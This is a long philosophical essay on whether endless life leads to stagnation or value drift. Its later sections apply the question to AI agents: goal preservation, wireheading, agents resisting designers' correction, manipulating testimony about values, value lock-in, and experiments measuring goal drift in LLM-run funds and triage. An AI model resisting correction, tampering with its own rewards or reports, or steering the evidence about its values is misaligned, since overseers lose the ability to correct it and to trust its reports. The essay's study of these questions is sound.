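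Elina is healthy and free to do as she likes. Williams thought her trouble was that she had a settled character, and that everything that could mean something to a woman of that character had already happened to her.

### What gives a person reason to go on living

Williams distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones. I may want a warm coat next winter if I am alive then, but I don't want to live until winter so that I can wear a coat. That desire is conditional. My desire to see my daughter grow up is categorical, because it gives me a reason to be alive in ten years. Most people have several categorical desires, and Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, stresses that for Williams a life loses its meaning only when all or most of them are gone. A man who gives up on his novel can still live for his garden and his sister.

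Williams set two conditions on a future that a person has reason to want. It must be she who lives it, and it must offer something to what she cares about now. Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, read him as thinking that having the same body is enough for the first condition, so that the second does most of the work. On either condition, he faces Elina with a dilemma:

1. Her character either stays fixed or keeps changing.
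2. If it stays fixed, only a limited range of things can matter to her. In time she will have done them all and will have no reason to go on.
3. If it keeps changing, she will always have something to live for, but the later woman's aims won't be connected to her present ones. She has no more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's.
4. So she has no reason to want to live forever.

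A very long-lived agent faces a dilemma between stagnation and drift. Advice to keep developing its values is meant to save it from ending like Elina, but may lead it to a future that serves nothing it now cares about.

An agent that cannot feel bored could still have this problem, because it might finish everything it wanted to do. Tanyi and Karlander point out that, for Williams, boredom is a reaction to an impoverished life, not what makes the life poor.

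### Whether a fixed character runs out of reasons

Gorman presents the second step as an argument about numbers. Suppose Elina could only ever care about 500 projects, and each takes her twenty years. If she pursues them one at a time, she will finish them all in 10,000 years, and an endless life would continue after that. The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether the list of projects is finite.

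Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think people who assume Elina would run out of worthwhile things to do are treating the supply as fixed. Suppose she finds 10,000 existing novels worth reading and reads 100 a year. If nobody writes another novel, she will finish in a century. If novelists produce 50 more each year that she would enjoy, her backlog will last two centuries, and after that she will still have 50 new novels a year.

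Shelly Kagan answers that new pursuits would stop feeling new. After a million paintings, you would have got all you could from painting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this treats a painting as if it were a piece of information. People who have had many friends don't conclude that they have got all they can from friendship.

John Martin Fischer also distinguishes pleasures that we want only once from pleasures that we can repeat, such as good food, music and sex. He thinks the repeatable ones can keep giving us reason to live if we space them out. Corliss Lamont made a similar point about water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years. Williams could reply that thirst is a conditional desire, so it doesn't give anyone a reason to stay alive.

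But some repeated pleasures seem worth staying alive for. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer borrows a test from Thomas Nagel in which you choose every Monday morning between another week of life in good health and a painless death. Fischer would choose the week every time, and he thinks this amounts to choosing to live forever. He would choose it even if he had no projects left, since a dog has no projects and its life can still be good for it. A bored passenger on a long flight still does the crossword and looks forward to a poor lunch, and she doesn't wish to die.

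If Fischer is right, stagnation need not lead to despair like Elina's. A man could have lunch with his friends every Sunday for a thousand years, learn nothing, and still have good reason each week to want the next lunch. His reply therefore helps people who want to live forever, but it weakens the case for a duty to develop. It also depends on temperament. Gorman accepts that some people might enjoy an endless life but thinks nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is sensible advice for someone who must choose once and for all, though it matters less if the choice can be made again each week.

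### Curiosity

Tanyi and Karlander accept that a person who chooses a longer life needs a fairly constant character, but deny that she must run out of reasons to live. Following Neil Levy, they argue that the desire for knowledge has no foreseeable end. We work out what there is to understand as we go, so we cannot picture the finished system, and the thought of having completed it cannot discourage us.

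Tanyi and Karlander distinguish two ways of being curious. A collector of facts masters one subject and hurries on to the next. They worry that after a few centuries he would either change with every new subject or care about nothing except collecting, and that he would lose his character either way. An observer wants to know what will happen next. She may follow an election, a comet or her neighbours' marriage without trying to influence any of them. Tanyi and Karlander think she can stay open to new experience without letting it change her.

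This avoids both stagnation and drift, because the observer's knowledge grows while her values stay the same. But it supports only one of the three kinds of development, since she can watch the world without learning a new skill or becoming kinder. Someone who watched three centuries of famine with interest, and was no more inclined to help than when she began, would also seem to have missed something, because properly understanding what she saw might well have changed her.

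Tanyi and Karlander themselves raise another doubt, that a desire can lose its force without being satisfied. A man may tire of following a war before he knows who will win. They think it implausible that curiosity must fade like this in everyone, but they have not shown that it will last. Nobody has observed a human mind at the age of five hundred, and *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

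### Changing one step at a time

Another reply is that Elina would change, but that this wouldn't matter so long as she changed gradually. Aaron Smuts objects that Williams overlooks a life in which old desires fade while new ones develop alongside them, as happens in most lives. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that toddlers have good reason to live into adulthood, even though they will then want things they would never consider wanting now.

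If the toddler has a reason to live to thirty, it can hardly come from her present desires, which are mostly for food and her mother. Her case suggests that some reasons to live don't depend on what one now cares about. That is a good objection to Williams's second condition, but it doesn't show that a series of small changes would satisfy it, which an adult with settled values would test better.

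Suppose a woman keeps 90% of what she cares about from each decade to the next, and never regains what she loses. At eighty, she still has about 66% of what she cared about at forty. After three hundred years, she has about 4% of what she started with. At this rate, most people can therefore still recognise their younger selves in old age, but an agent that lives for centuries cannot.

It also matters which values she loses. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, cites studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols in which people imagined meeting a man they had last seen forty years earlier, when he was 25. They were most likely to call him a different person if his moral traits had changed, for example if he could no longer tell right from wrong. Changes in his memory or preferences made less difference. These are judgements about what kind of person he has become,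 and the researchers do not take them to show that he has literally been replaced.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor takes the elixir in 1700 and runs a free clinic for the poor. After fifty years she begins to charge the patients who can afford it, because their fees buy medicine for the others. Later she sees paying patients first, since the clinic would close without them. Then she moves to a richer district and sends money back. Eventually she spends the money on research, which may save more lives. By 2000 she treats only the rich, loves the research for its own sake, and thinks the poor should look after themselves.

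At each stage the doctor could see the sense in the next step, yet the woman of 1700 would be horrified by the woman of 2000. This is possible because I can approve of the person I will be in fifty years, and she can approve of the person she will be fifty years after that, without my approving of that later person.

The doctor made each change, except perhaps the last, for reasons she accepted at the time, so the changes were not drift. But by the standard she held in 1700, the whole series was corruption. Someone who checked only whether each self endorsed the next would have found very little wrong.

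But as the case of the Russian's cruel neighbour showed, her first self's horror doesn't prove that she became worse. A slave trader might become an abolitionist by equally small steps.

Gradual change does provide a reason to go on living at every stage. Tanyi and Karlander distinguish choosing eternity once from repeatedly choosing a further period. If the doctor had to choose once, in 1700, and could foresee the year 2000, she would probably refuse, but she might accept every time if she could choose ten more years every ten years. So Smuts can explain why a very long life could always seem worth continuing to the person living it. But he has not shown that the doctor's first self has reason to want all of it, or that she is developing and not just changing.

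Tanyi and Karlander try to strengthen Williams's side with two ideas from his other work. The first is that a person has reason to want only what she could reach from her present motives by sound deliberation. This rules out changes caused by hypnosis or by a sudden conversion like Saul's on the road to Damascus, but it allows most of the doctor's steps. The second is that people discover things they cannot bring themselves to do. If the doctor found that she could not turn away a sick child, she would never become the woman of 2000. Tanyi and Karlander conclude that character cannot change without limit, though they admit it is unclear how rigid these incapacities are.

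Even if Elina's commitments are rigid, she won't necessarily run out of reasons to live. A woman who can't turn away a sick child can still take up astronomy, move to Peru and fall in love. A few fixed commitments leave plenty of room for growth and, if they are good ones, may make it safer.

The doctor could have compared herself with her starting point as well as with her previous self. If she had written down her reasons for each change and reread them every fifty years, she would have seen in 1950 that she first charged fees to keep a clinic open for the poor, and that the clinic no longer existed. She had dropped the purpose that justified the early changes without deciding to. The slave trader dropped his purpose too, but he could say when he stopped caring about his profits and what he had learned about the people he sold. A clever doctor might invent an equally good story, so the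 comparison proves nothing by itself, but it would at least force her to look for a reason.

### Losing what one values

Mitchell-Yellin thinks the debate has paid too much attention to desires. Once I buy a watch I wanted, it no longer makes sense for me to want to get it, but I can go on valuing it for as long as I have it. On Mitchell-Yellin's account, to value something is to be disposed to think it good, to be glad or sorry about how it fares, to see reasons for responding in these ways, and to want to protect or promote it. The work of protecting something may never end, so a person with values need not run out of reasons to live just because she has got what she wanted.

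Cheshire Calhoun objects that people can exhaust their capacity to do anything with a thing even while it remains valuable. Mitchell-Yellin answers with a lifelong Red Sox fan, and with a woman in her eighties who married at eighteen and holds her husband's hand as he dies. These cases show that people can care about something for more than sixty years, but as he partly concedes, they are weak evidence that people could do so for six hundred.

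Mitchell-Yellin thinks the greater danger is that the things Elina values will stop existing. An immortal who marries a mortal will lose the marriage, and someone who loves a particular beach may see the ocean cover it. He thinks a person cannot sensibly go on valuing what no longer exists, although she can treasure her memories of it.

Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds a related problem in a passage of Williams that most readers pass over. Even if the world keeps offering Elina new experiences, she can keep a fixed character only by not letting them affect her. Behrendt compares her to an older person who complains that the shops have closed and nobody speaks properly any more. Unlike Elina, this person still cares about things and withdraws to protect them, but she can then do little about them. A fixed character can therefore cut someone off from the world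 either because too little changes for her or because too much does.

Devotion gives a long-lived agent a better reason to develop than boredom does. Suppose a woman has looked after a forest for four hundred years. She doesn't need a new passion, since the forest still needs care. But she will have to learn about new diseases, new laws and a warmer climate, and she will need patience with each new generation of officials. Her devotion stays the same, but it requires her knowledge and skill to grow. If a fire destroys the forest, she will also need to be able to care about something else, which will be much harder if she has spent four centuries refusing to let anything new matter to her.

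### Ordinary lives and the duty to develop

As Behrendt reports, Samuel Scheffler thinks Williams's argument is really about how a settled character can get in the way of taking an interest in the world, rather than about immortality. He thinks this happens in ordinary mortal lives too. A history teacher may love the French Revolution because of the sort of person she is, and for the same reason be unable to care much about anything else. After thirty years of teaching it, she may be as tired of it as Elina is of singing. If she lets her interests change completely, she may wonder whether she is still the woman who chose to teach.

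Scheffler seems right about this, so a long life doesn't create a new duty. It makes an existing problem more pressing, one that most people escape only because they die first. It also changes what a person has reason to do about that problem, in different ways for abilities, knowledge and values.

Long life weakens the pressure to develop any particular ability soon. An imperfect duty leaves open when to act, so someone who expected to live forever could put off learning the cello century after century without ever clearly failing in her duty. Todd May thinks that immortals would always have time, and Scheffler argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that we could not stay confident that our activities are worthwhile if we never died. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that a person who never aged could still die by falling down a well. They cite a calculation by Steven Austad that she would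 live 5,775 years on average. She would also have nearer deadlines. For example, if she wants to talk to her Polish neighbour in his own language, she has to learn it while he is alive.

Her reasons to acquire knowledge become stronger the longer she lives. The world will differ more and more from the one she learned about, and she will more often have to choose without understanding her options. This would be true even if her values never changed.

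A long life increases both the risk that one's values never change and the risk that they change without one noticing where the changes lead. The best policy is probably to stay willing to revise what one cares about, and to check occasionally how much it has changed and why. This is a more cautious duty than simply to keep developing, and it becomes more important the longer one lives.

If the woman of forty took Elina's elixir, her resolution to learn nothing and stay the same would have to last three hundred years. Fischer has shown that she might still enjoy her lunches, but she would be keeping accounts in a currency that no longer existed, and the friends who could rely on her would all be dead. To be reliable to anyone else, she would first have to get to know them, which would break her resolution.

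## The agent that can rewrite its own goals

The doctor who took the elixir changed her values over three centuries without seeing where the changes were leading. Suppose an agent could instead read its own goals as a programmer reads code, and replace any of them instantly. It would be much less likely to drift, and if its goals were poor, it could adopt better ones. But it would first have to judge the new goals, and if it judged them by the goals it already had, it might never find a reason to change.

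The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced artificial agent would protect its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, the agent would work against its original goal. So as long as it still loves books, it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its code.

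The argument uses the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. It has four steps:

1. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, according to the utility function it has when it chooses.
2. Replacing that function is also an act, and its main effect is that the agent will pursue something else from then on.
3. According to the present function, a future in which the agent pursues something else is nearly always worse than one in which it carries on as before.
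4. So the agent will nearly always keep its utility function and stop others from changing it.

The same reasoning favours developing knowledge and abilities. An agent that finds a faster way to learn will do better at its goals for as long as it exists, so Omohundro expects such agents to keep improving themselves. He also expects them to study themselves carefully first, in case an improvement alters their goals by accident. The woman of forty could use this argument to defend keeping her values as they are. But it would also give her a reason to learn whatever helps her keep honest accounts and be a reliable friend, and she has resolved against such learning.

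### When a goal recommends its own replacement

Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might save memory by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would use up its resources, and show this desire to a rival so that the rival leaves it alone. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent that wants only to make paperclips. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would leave more paperclips in the world than refusing, the agent should obey.

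Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a neater case. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing that changes its goal back, so the agent can't pursue its goal without losing it.

In these cases, changing the agent's goal would serve the goal it has now, just as taking a pay cut may help a man keep his job. None of the cases shows that the new goal is better, so they don't give the agent a reason to develop its values.

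Gallow also asks how often an agent would keep its desires if we knew nothing about what they were. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever it prefers. If it changes them, it will certainly take *a*. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one it now wants most, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow expects a similar bias in many other decisions but not all, so Omohundro's third step describes only a tendency.

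An agent may also have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. The same point applies to changes to an agent's goals. An agent that loves books and also wants its owners to have the final say about its goals might let them change those goals, even if some books would suffer.

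### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, make a more basic objection. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from having good reasons for those ends, and Omohundro's argument relies only on the first kind of rationality. An agent can do everything a goal requires until it abandons the goal, and when it then does nothing for the goal, it no longer has that goal. So it never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has.

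Kant's idle man escaped in much the same way, by giving up an aim instead of training for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a view on which rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending the means. On this view, a person can become rational again by dropping the end. The supplement adds that some ways of escaping the combination seem less rational than others. Someone who stops believing that she must study to pass an exam, just because studying is dull, seems less rational than someone who decides not to take the exam.

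In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. According to Southan and his colleagues, she is not irrational if she doesn't press the button. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is refusing a necessary means.

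The critic seems right about Marian, because her goal is for the wall to be blue, and losing interest in the wall won't make it blue. The objection would succeed if she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time, but then having no goals would serve her just as well. Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and denies only that an agent must keep it to be rational. So Omohundro's argument needs the assumption in its first step, that the agent uses its current goals to judge a future in which its goals have changed.

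### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically what happens with and without this assumption. In their model, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then.
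- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't foresee that changing the function will change how it acts.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees how a change would affect what it does.

Suppose an agent that looks after books could change its goal to collecting stamps. If it keeps its present goal, the result will be worth 100 by its present values. If it switches, it will neglect most of the books, so the result will be worth only 20 by its present values. But stamps are easy to find, so the result will be worth 1,000 by its new values.

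| Agent | Value it expects from keeping its goals | Value it expects from switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | May do either |
| Realistic | 100 | 20 | Keeps its goals |

The ignorant agent expects to keep looking after books whatever it does to its goals, so it is indifferent between keeping and changing them. If it happens to change them, the result will be worth 20 by its original values. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could damage itself by accident.

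The hedonistic agent has no reason to stop at stamps. In the model, each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each successive step by another factor of γ, which is less than 1. The most it can get is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues prove that it can expect this maximum by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goal this way, and it then values losing as highly as winning.

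This agent changes its values whenever it can find ones that are easier to satisfy, which is hardly development. Richard Pettigrew's activist was similarly tempted to come to like an oppressive society instead of improving it. If stamp collecting has a utility of 1,000 and looking after books has a utility of 100, that doesn't make stamp collecting ten times as good, because a different utility function could give the same stamps a million.

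A realistic chess program would leave its goal alone, because it would foresee that changing the goal would make it stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing as well as possible, every later version of it will also choose as well as possible by the first version's utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. They admit that it is nearly true by definition that such an agent does well by its original values. The theorem doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The program could still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins that never happened.

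In the model, the agent knows exactly how each modification would change it. When the doctor who took the elixir first charged her patients a fee, she did not know how doing so would change her. An agent like her could make the same mistake even if it cared only about its present values, because it might not see that a useful change would lead it away from them.

### The conflict with developing one's values

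Only the realistic agent of the three reliably serves its initial values, and it seems to have no reason ever to improve them. If it started out wanting to burn books, it would protect that desire just as carefully. Parfit's young Russian and his cruel neighbour both reasoned like realistic agents when they restricted their own future choices, and the reasoning worked equally well for both.

Everitt and colleagues recognise that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' later attempts to correct it. Even if the designers planned for it to learn better values by replacing its utility function as it gains experience, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

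Suppose an agent now wants only to preserve books, and it can get a result worth 10 by locking them in a vault. Its designers offer it a course that has a 40% chance of making it care only about whether people read the books. It would then lend them out until they fell apart, which is worth 0 by its present values. Taking the course is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and refusing is worth 10, so the agent will refuse even if the course would have taught it something true.

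### An agent that is unsure what is valuable

The main way out of this conflict is to give the agent some uncertainty about what is valuable. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in 2011. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it starts with several possible utility functions and a probability for each, and has a rule for revising these probabilities in the light of its experience. If *a* is an act, *h* a possible history of what the agent does and observes, and *U* a possible utility function, then the agent chooses the act for which this sum is highest:

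Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)]

The part in square brackets is the history's average value across the utility functions that might be right, given what the agent would know by then. The first sum averages this value over all the histories that might follow from the act. The explanation's example is a drone that can bring you a sandwich at home or at work. If the drone isn't sure which you would value more, it has a reason to find out before it sets off.

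Now suppose the library agent is 60% confident that what matters is preserving books and 40% confident that it is getting people to read them. The vault is worth 10 if the first view is right and 0 if the second is. Lending the books out is worth 0 if the first is right and 10 if the second is. The agent can also inquire first, without losing any value, and learn for certain which view is right.

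| | Preserving matters (60%) | Reading matters (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vault | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lend the books | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Inquire, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Acting now is worth at most 6 and inquiring first is worth 10, so the agent should inquire first. This is Good's theorem about free evidence, applied to what the agent values. The realistic agent with fixed goals saw the course of learning as a 40% risk of being converted to something worthless, whereas the uncertain agent sees inquiry as a way to avoid a 40% risk of serving the wrong value. The uncertain agent therefore has no reason to make itself unable to learn.

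This resolves the conflict within the limits of the example. An agent can have a reason to change what it pursues without first abandoning the standard by which it chooses. But the example makes several assumptions, including some large ones.

### What the agent has to keep fixed

First, the agent needs a rule for what counts as evidence about value. The agent might ask the library's founders, ask its readers or consider the arguments for itself, and these methods could lead to different answers. The rule has to specify in advance what makes a change of values an improvement, which was so hard to settle in the Russian's case.

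Once the agent has such a rule, Omohundro's argument applies to the rule. An agent that treats the founders' opinion as decisive will refuse a proposal to listen to the readers instead, because it foresees that it would then sometimes act against the founders' opinion. A rule of believing whatever the arsonist said would be just as hard to change. So such an agent can improve its opinions about what is valuable, but it can't improve how it forms them unless the rule allows for that.

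This is less damaging than it sounds, because an agent with a fixed rule like "Follow the best arguments you can find" could still end up with very different goals from the ones it started with. People also have to rely on some standard when they revise their values, but unlike Dewey's agent, they usually couldn't write it down, and they sometimes change it. Agnes Callard's student gradually learns what counts as a good reason for loving a quartet, and a fixed rule for weighing evidence may not describe her well.

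The agent must also start with some doubt. If the cruel neighbour assigns zero probability to the idea that peasants matter, no evidence can change his mind, because conditionalization never raises a probability of zero. Evidence is also worth less to an agent that is more certain, so an agent that was open to correction at first could end up almost as settled as one that never had doubts.

A third assumption is that the two values share a common scale. In the example, 10 units of preserving books count as much as 10 units of people reading them, but neither value implies that they should. If we instead count the best result for readers as 20, lending the books now is worth 0.4 × 20, or 8, which is more than the vault, still worth 6. The agent would then choose differently without having learned anything. A free and conclusive inquiry is the best choice on either scale, but an agent that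 has to act before it can finish inquiring needs to know which scale is right. Philosophers who weigh moral theories against each other face the same difficulty.

Finally, the agent must not be able to influence the answer. Suppose the best it can achieve is worth 10 if preserving books matters and 5 if reading does. An honest inquiry then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8. But if the agent's rule is that whatever the head librarian answers is right, however the agent obtained the answer, it can ask a leading question that is certain to get the answer "preserve them", and expect 10. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out the conditions under which some agents have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

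A better rule for evidence would help here too. An agent that knew it had asked a leading question should learn nothing from the reply, and would remain only 60% confident that books should go into the vault. The vault would then be worth 6, so the agent would do better to ask honestly. But its designers would have to anticipate every way of pressuring a librarian, or give the agent a general understanding of what makes testimony worthless.

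### How long an agent could keep its goals

People who try to fix their values forever usually fail, if only because they die. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial agents could succeed. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, it argues, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would make value lock-in possible, in which one set of values is fixed so firmly that correcting it later is very hard or impossible.

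We can't ask the writers of the Bible what they think about a new technology, but an institution could store a whole artificial mind and start it up whenever a hard question arose. Keeping several digital copies would also make errors easy to repair. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being damaged between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

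The second step is harder because correct copying doesn't protect an agent from changes that come from learning. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if artificial agents are similar, new experience might shift what they care about. Forethought suggests that the institution could regularly reset its agents to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original, tell them the facts in different orders and have them discuss the answer. Agents that had learned less could also supervise those that had learned more.

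The third step is to keep enemies out. A single institution that already dominated the world could use loyal artificial agents to watch everyone else and stop them from building a rival. Forethought considers the arguments about memory and defence solid, but is less sure that agents can be given the right goals and that those goals can be kept from drifting. It is especially confident that such an institution could last a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long in complete stagnation.

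Forethought argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Even its feasibility depends on solving problems that nobody has solved, and on one institution gaining enormous power. To prevent drift, the institution can stop its agents from hearing an argument that keeps unsettling them, and in the extreme it can forbid philosophy and halt technological progress. Values that made no sense could then survive simply because nobody was free to notice. So an agent determined never to drift may have to stop learning, whereas the forester who lived for four hundred years could keep her devotion only by learning more.

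How consistently existing AI agents keep their goals over long runs is an empirical question. But if goals can stay stable for a very long time, an agent with good values has to decide whether it wants them to.

### Fixing good values or leaving them open

The case for fixing good values in place is that they are easy to lose. An agent that remains open to persuasion can also be persuaded by someone who wants to destroy its values, and a society that has abolished torture might bring it back during a period of fear. Forethought suggests that people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary just to prevent anyone from locking in bad values later.

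The case against fixing an agent's values is that the people who fix them may be wrong, and nobody could then correct the mistake. Suppose right values are worth 10 and wrong ones 0, and the agent thinks its values are right with probability *p*. If it leaves them open, right values will become wrong with probability *c*, and wrong ones will become right with probability *d*. Fixing them has an expected value of 10*p*, and leaving them open has an expected value of 10[*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*d*]. Leaving them open is better if (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pc*.

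If *d* is one half, an agent that is 90% confident in its values should leave them open only if the risk of corruption is below about 5.6%. An agent that is 60% confident can accept a risk of up to a third. So openness isn't always safer, and an agent surrounded by skilful liars might do better to stop listening.

But the agent has to estimate *p* from its present point of view. The cruel neighbour would have put it at 99%, and many defenders of serfdom were presumably as sure of themselves as its critics were. An agent that knows how often confident people have been wrong should lower its own estimate. It can also usually fix its values next year if it leaves them open now, but it can't reopen them once they are fixed. This favours waiting unless the danger of corruption is close. Forethought makes the related point that a group could gradually make its values more stable as it became more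 confident in them.

The agent can also protect its goals from most sources of change while leaving them open to a few. Forethought thinks it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change the institution endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The library agent could refuse any goal a stranger writes into its code, but agree to change its goals after a public hearing in which readers and librarians answered each other's arguments.

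This policy still needs a fixed rule, since somebody has to decide who may speak at the hearing and how it reaches a verdict. A patient arsonist might still win over the readers. But people who object to the procedure can at least say so at the next hearing, whereas an agent with fixed goals would have no reason to hold one. If an agent like this has a duty to develop its values, the duty may require very little change when its values are already good, but the agent would have to keep holding hearings and be prepared for a verdict against its current values.

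## AI agents observed to drift or stagnate

The library agent could read its own goals and protect them, but today's AI agents have much less control over theirs. Most consist of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, connected to tools such as a web browser or a trading account. People usually give the agent a goal in written instructions called a system prompt. The agent then works through many steps, adding what it reads and does to the text it uses to choose the next step. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents keep to their original goals during this process.

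### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of more profitable rivals, but was never told to change its goal. In another version, its goal was profit and the pressure came from people worried about the environment.

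The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was under pressure and when it was left alone. An agent that invested 80% this way when left alone and 60% under pressure would have a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions ended between 0.25 and 0.37. So the agents did not just drift towards one goal they had always preferred. When the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", all four models drifted much less.

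In a second, harder test, the agent had to seek profit for a while in order to cut emissions later, and then notice when to switch. The longer the agents spent seeking profit, the more they drifted from the original goal afterwards. People face a similar risk when they take a well-paid job to fund a life of charity and end up caring mainly about the pay. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64. Agents were generally worse at selling the polluting shares they already owned than at buying clean ones.

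Most of the drift does not seem to come from agents losing track of instructions they read long ago, since it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these replies an agent had in its record, the worse it did afterwards, which suggests that agents tend to copy whatever they seem to have been doing. This explanation would make the drift more like habit than forgetting or persuasion, but it remains tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

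### Taking over another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models hardly drifted during 30 quarters of environmental pressure when told to seek profit. The researchers then gave them the record of a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, and had them manage it for ten more quarters.

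Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and worsened it. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. This looks like weakness of will, though some models may instead have misunderstood the task. GPT-5-mini did much better when the prompt made clear that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held.

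After 15 quarters of another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A tendency to continue an established pattern could explain both why some agents adopt another agent's drift and why some keep pursuing a goal after their instructions change. An agent with this tendency may look steadfast only because nothing has disturbed the pattern.

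A model can resist subtle pressure and still disobey its system prompt. When a user's message directly contradicted the prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the prompt in every run. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had resisted the subtler pressure of emails and news. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results may not describe the agents people use now.

### Whether the agents' values changed

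Menon and colleagues also put agents in charge of the queue in a simulated emergency room. Their system prompt required them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration urged them to put the sickest patients first. Patients in critical condition had a 20% chance of dying at each step. If an agent moved a dying uninsured patient ahead of an insured one with a sprained ankle, its drift score rose.

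Most of the newer models kept to the rule, though by ordinary medical standards they would have done better to drift from it. An assigned goal is not a virtue, and an agent that sticks to a bad one is no more admirable than Parfit's cruel neighbour would be if he never softened towards the peasants. These experiments usefully measure how steadily an agent follows instructions, but not whether it is getting better or worse.

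An agent can change what it does without changing what it cares about. A babysitter told to keep the children indoors will take them outside if she smells gas, but her values haven't drifted. In the investment fund, Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. One email, for example, argued that the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit. An agent that gave up its emissions target in response to such an appeal may have been acting on values it already had.

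When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end what their goal was, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the competing goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini had therefore changed how it described its goal as well as how it invested, but it had just read a long record of itself seeking profit and may simply have inferred its goal from that. Arike and colleagues make no claims about what goes on inside the models, and they tested only goals given in a prompt. The experiment did not retrain the models, so an agent starting again with a blank record would have shown no trace of the earlier drift.

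### When an agent keeps its memories

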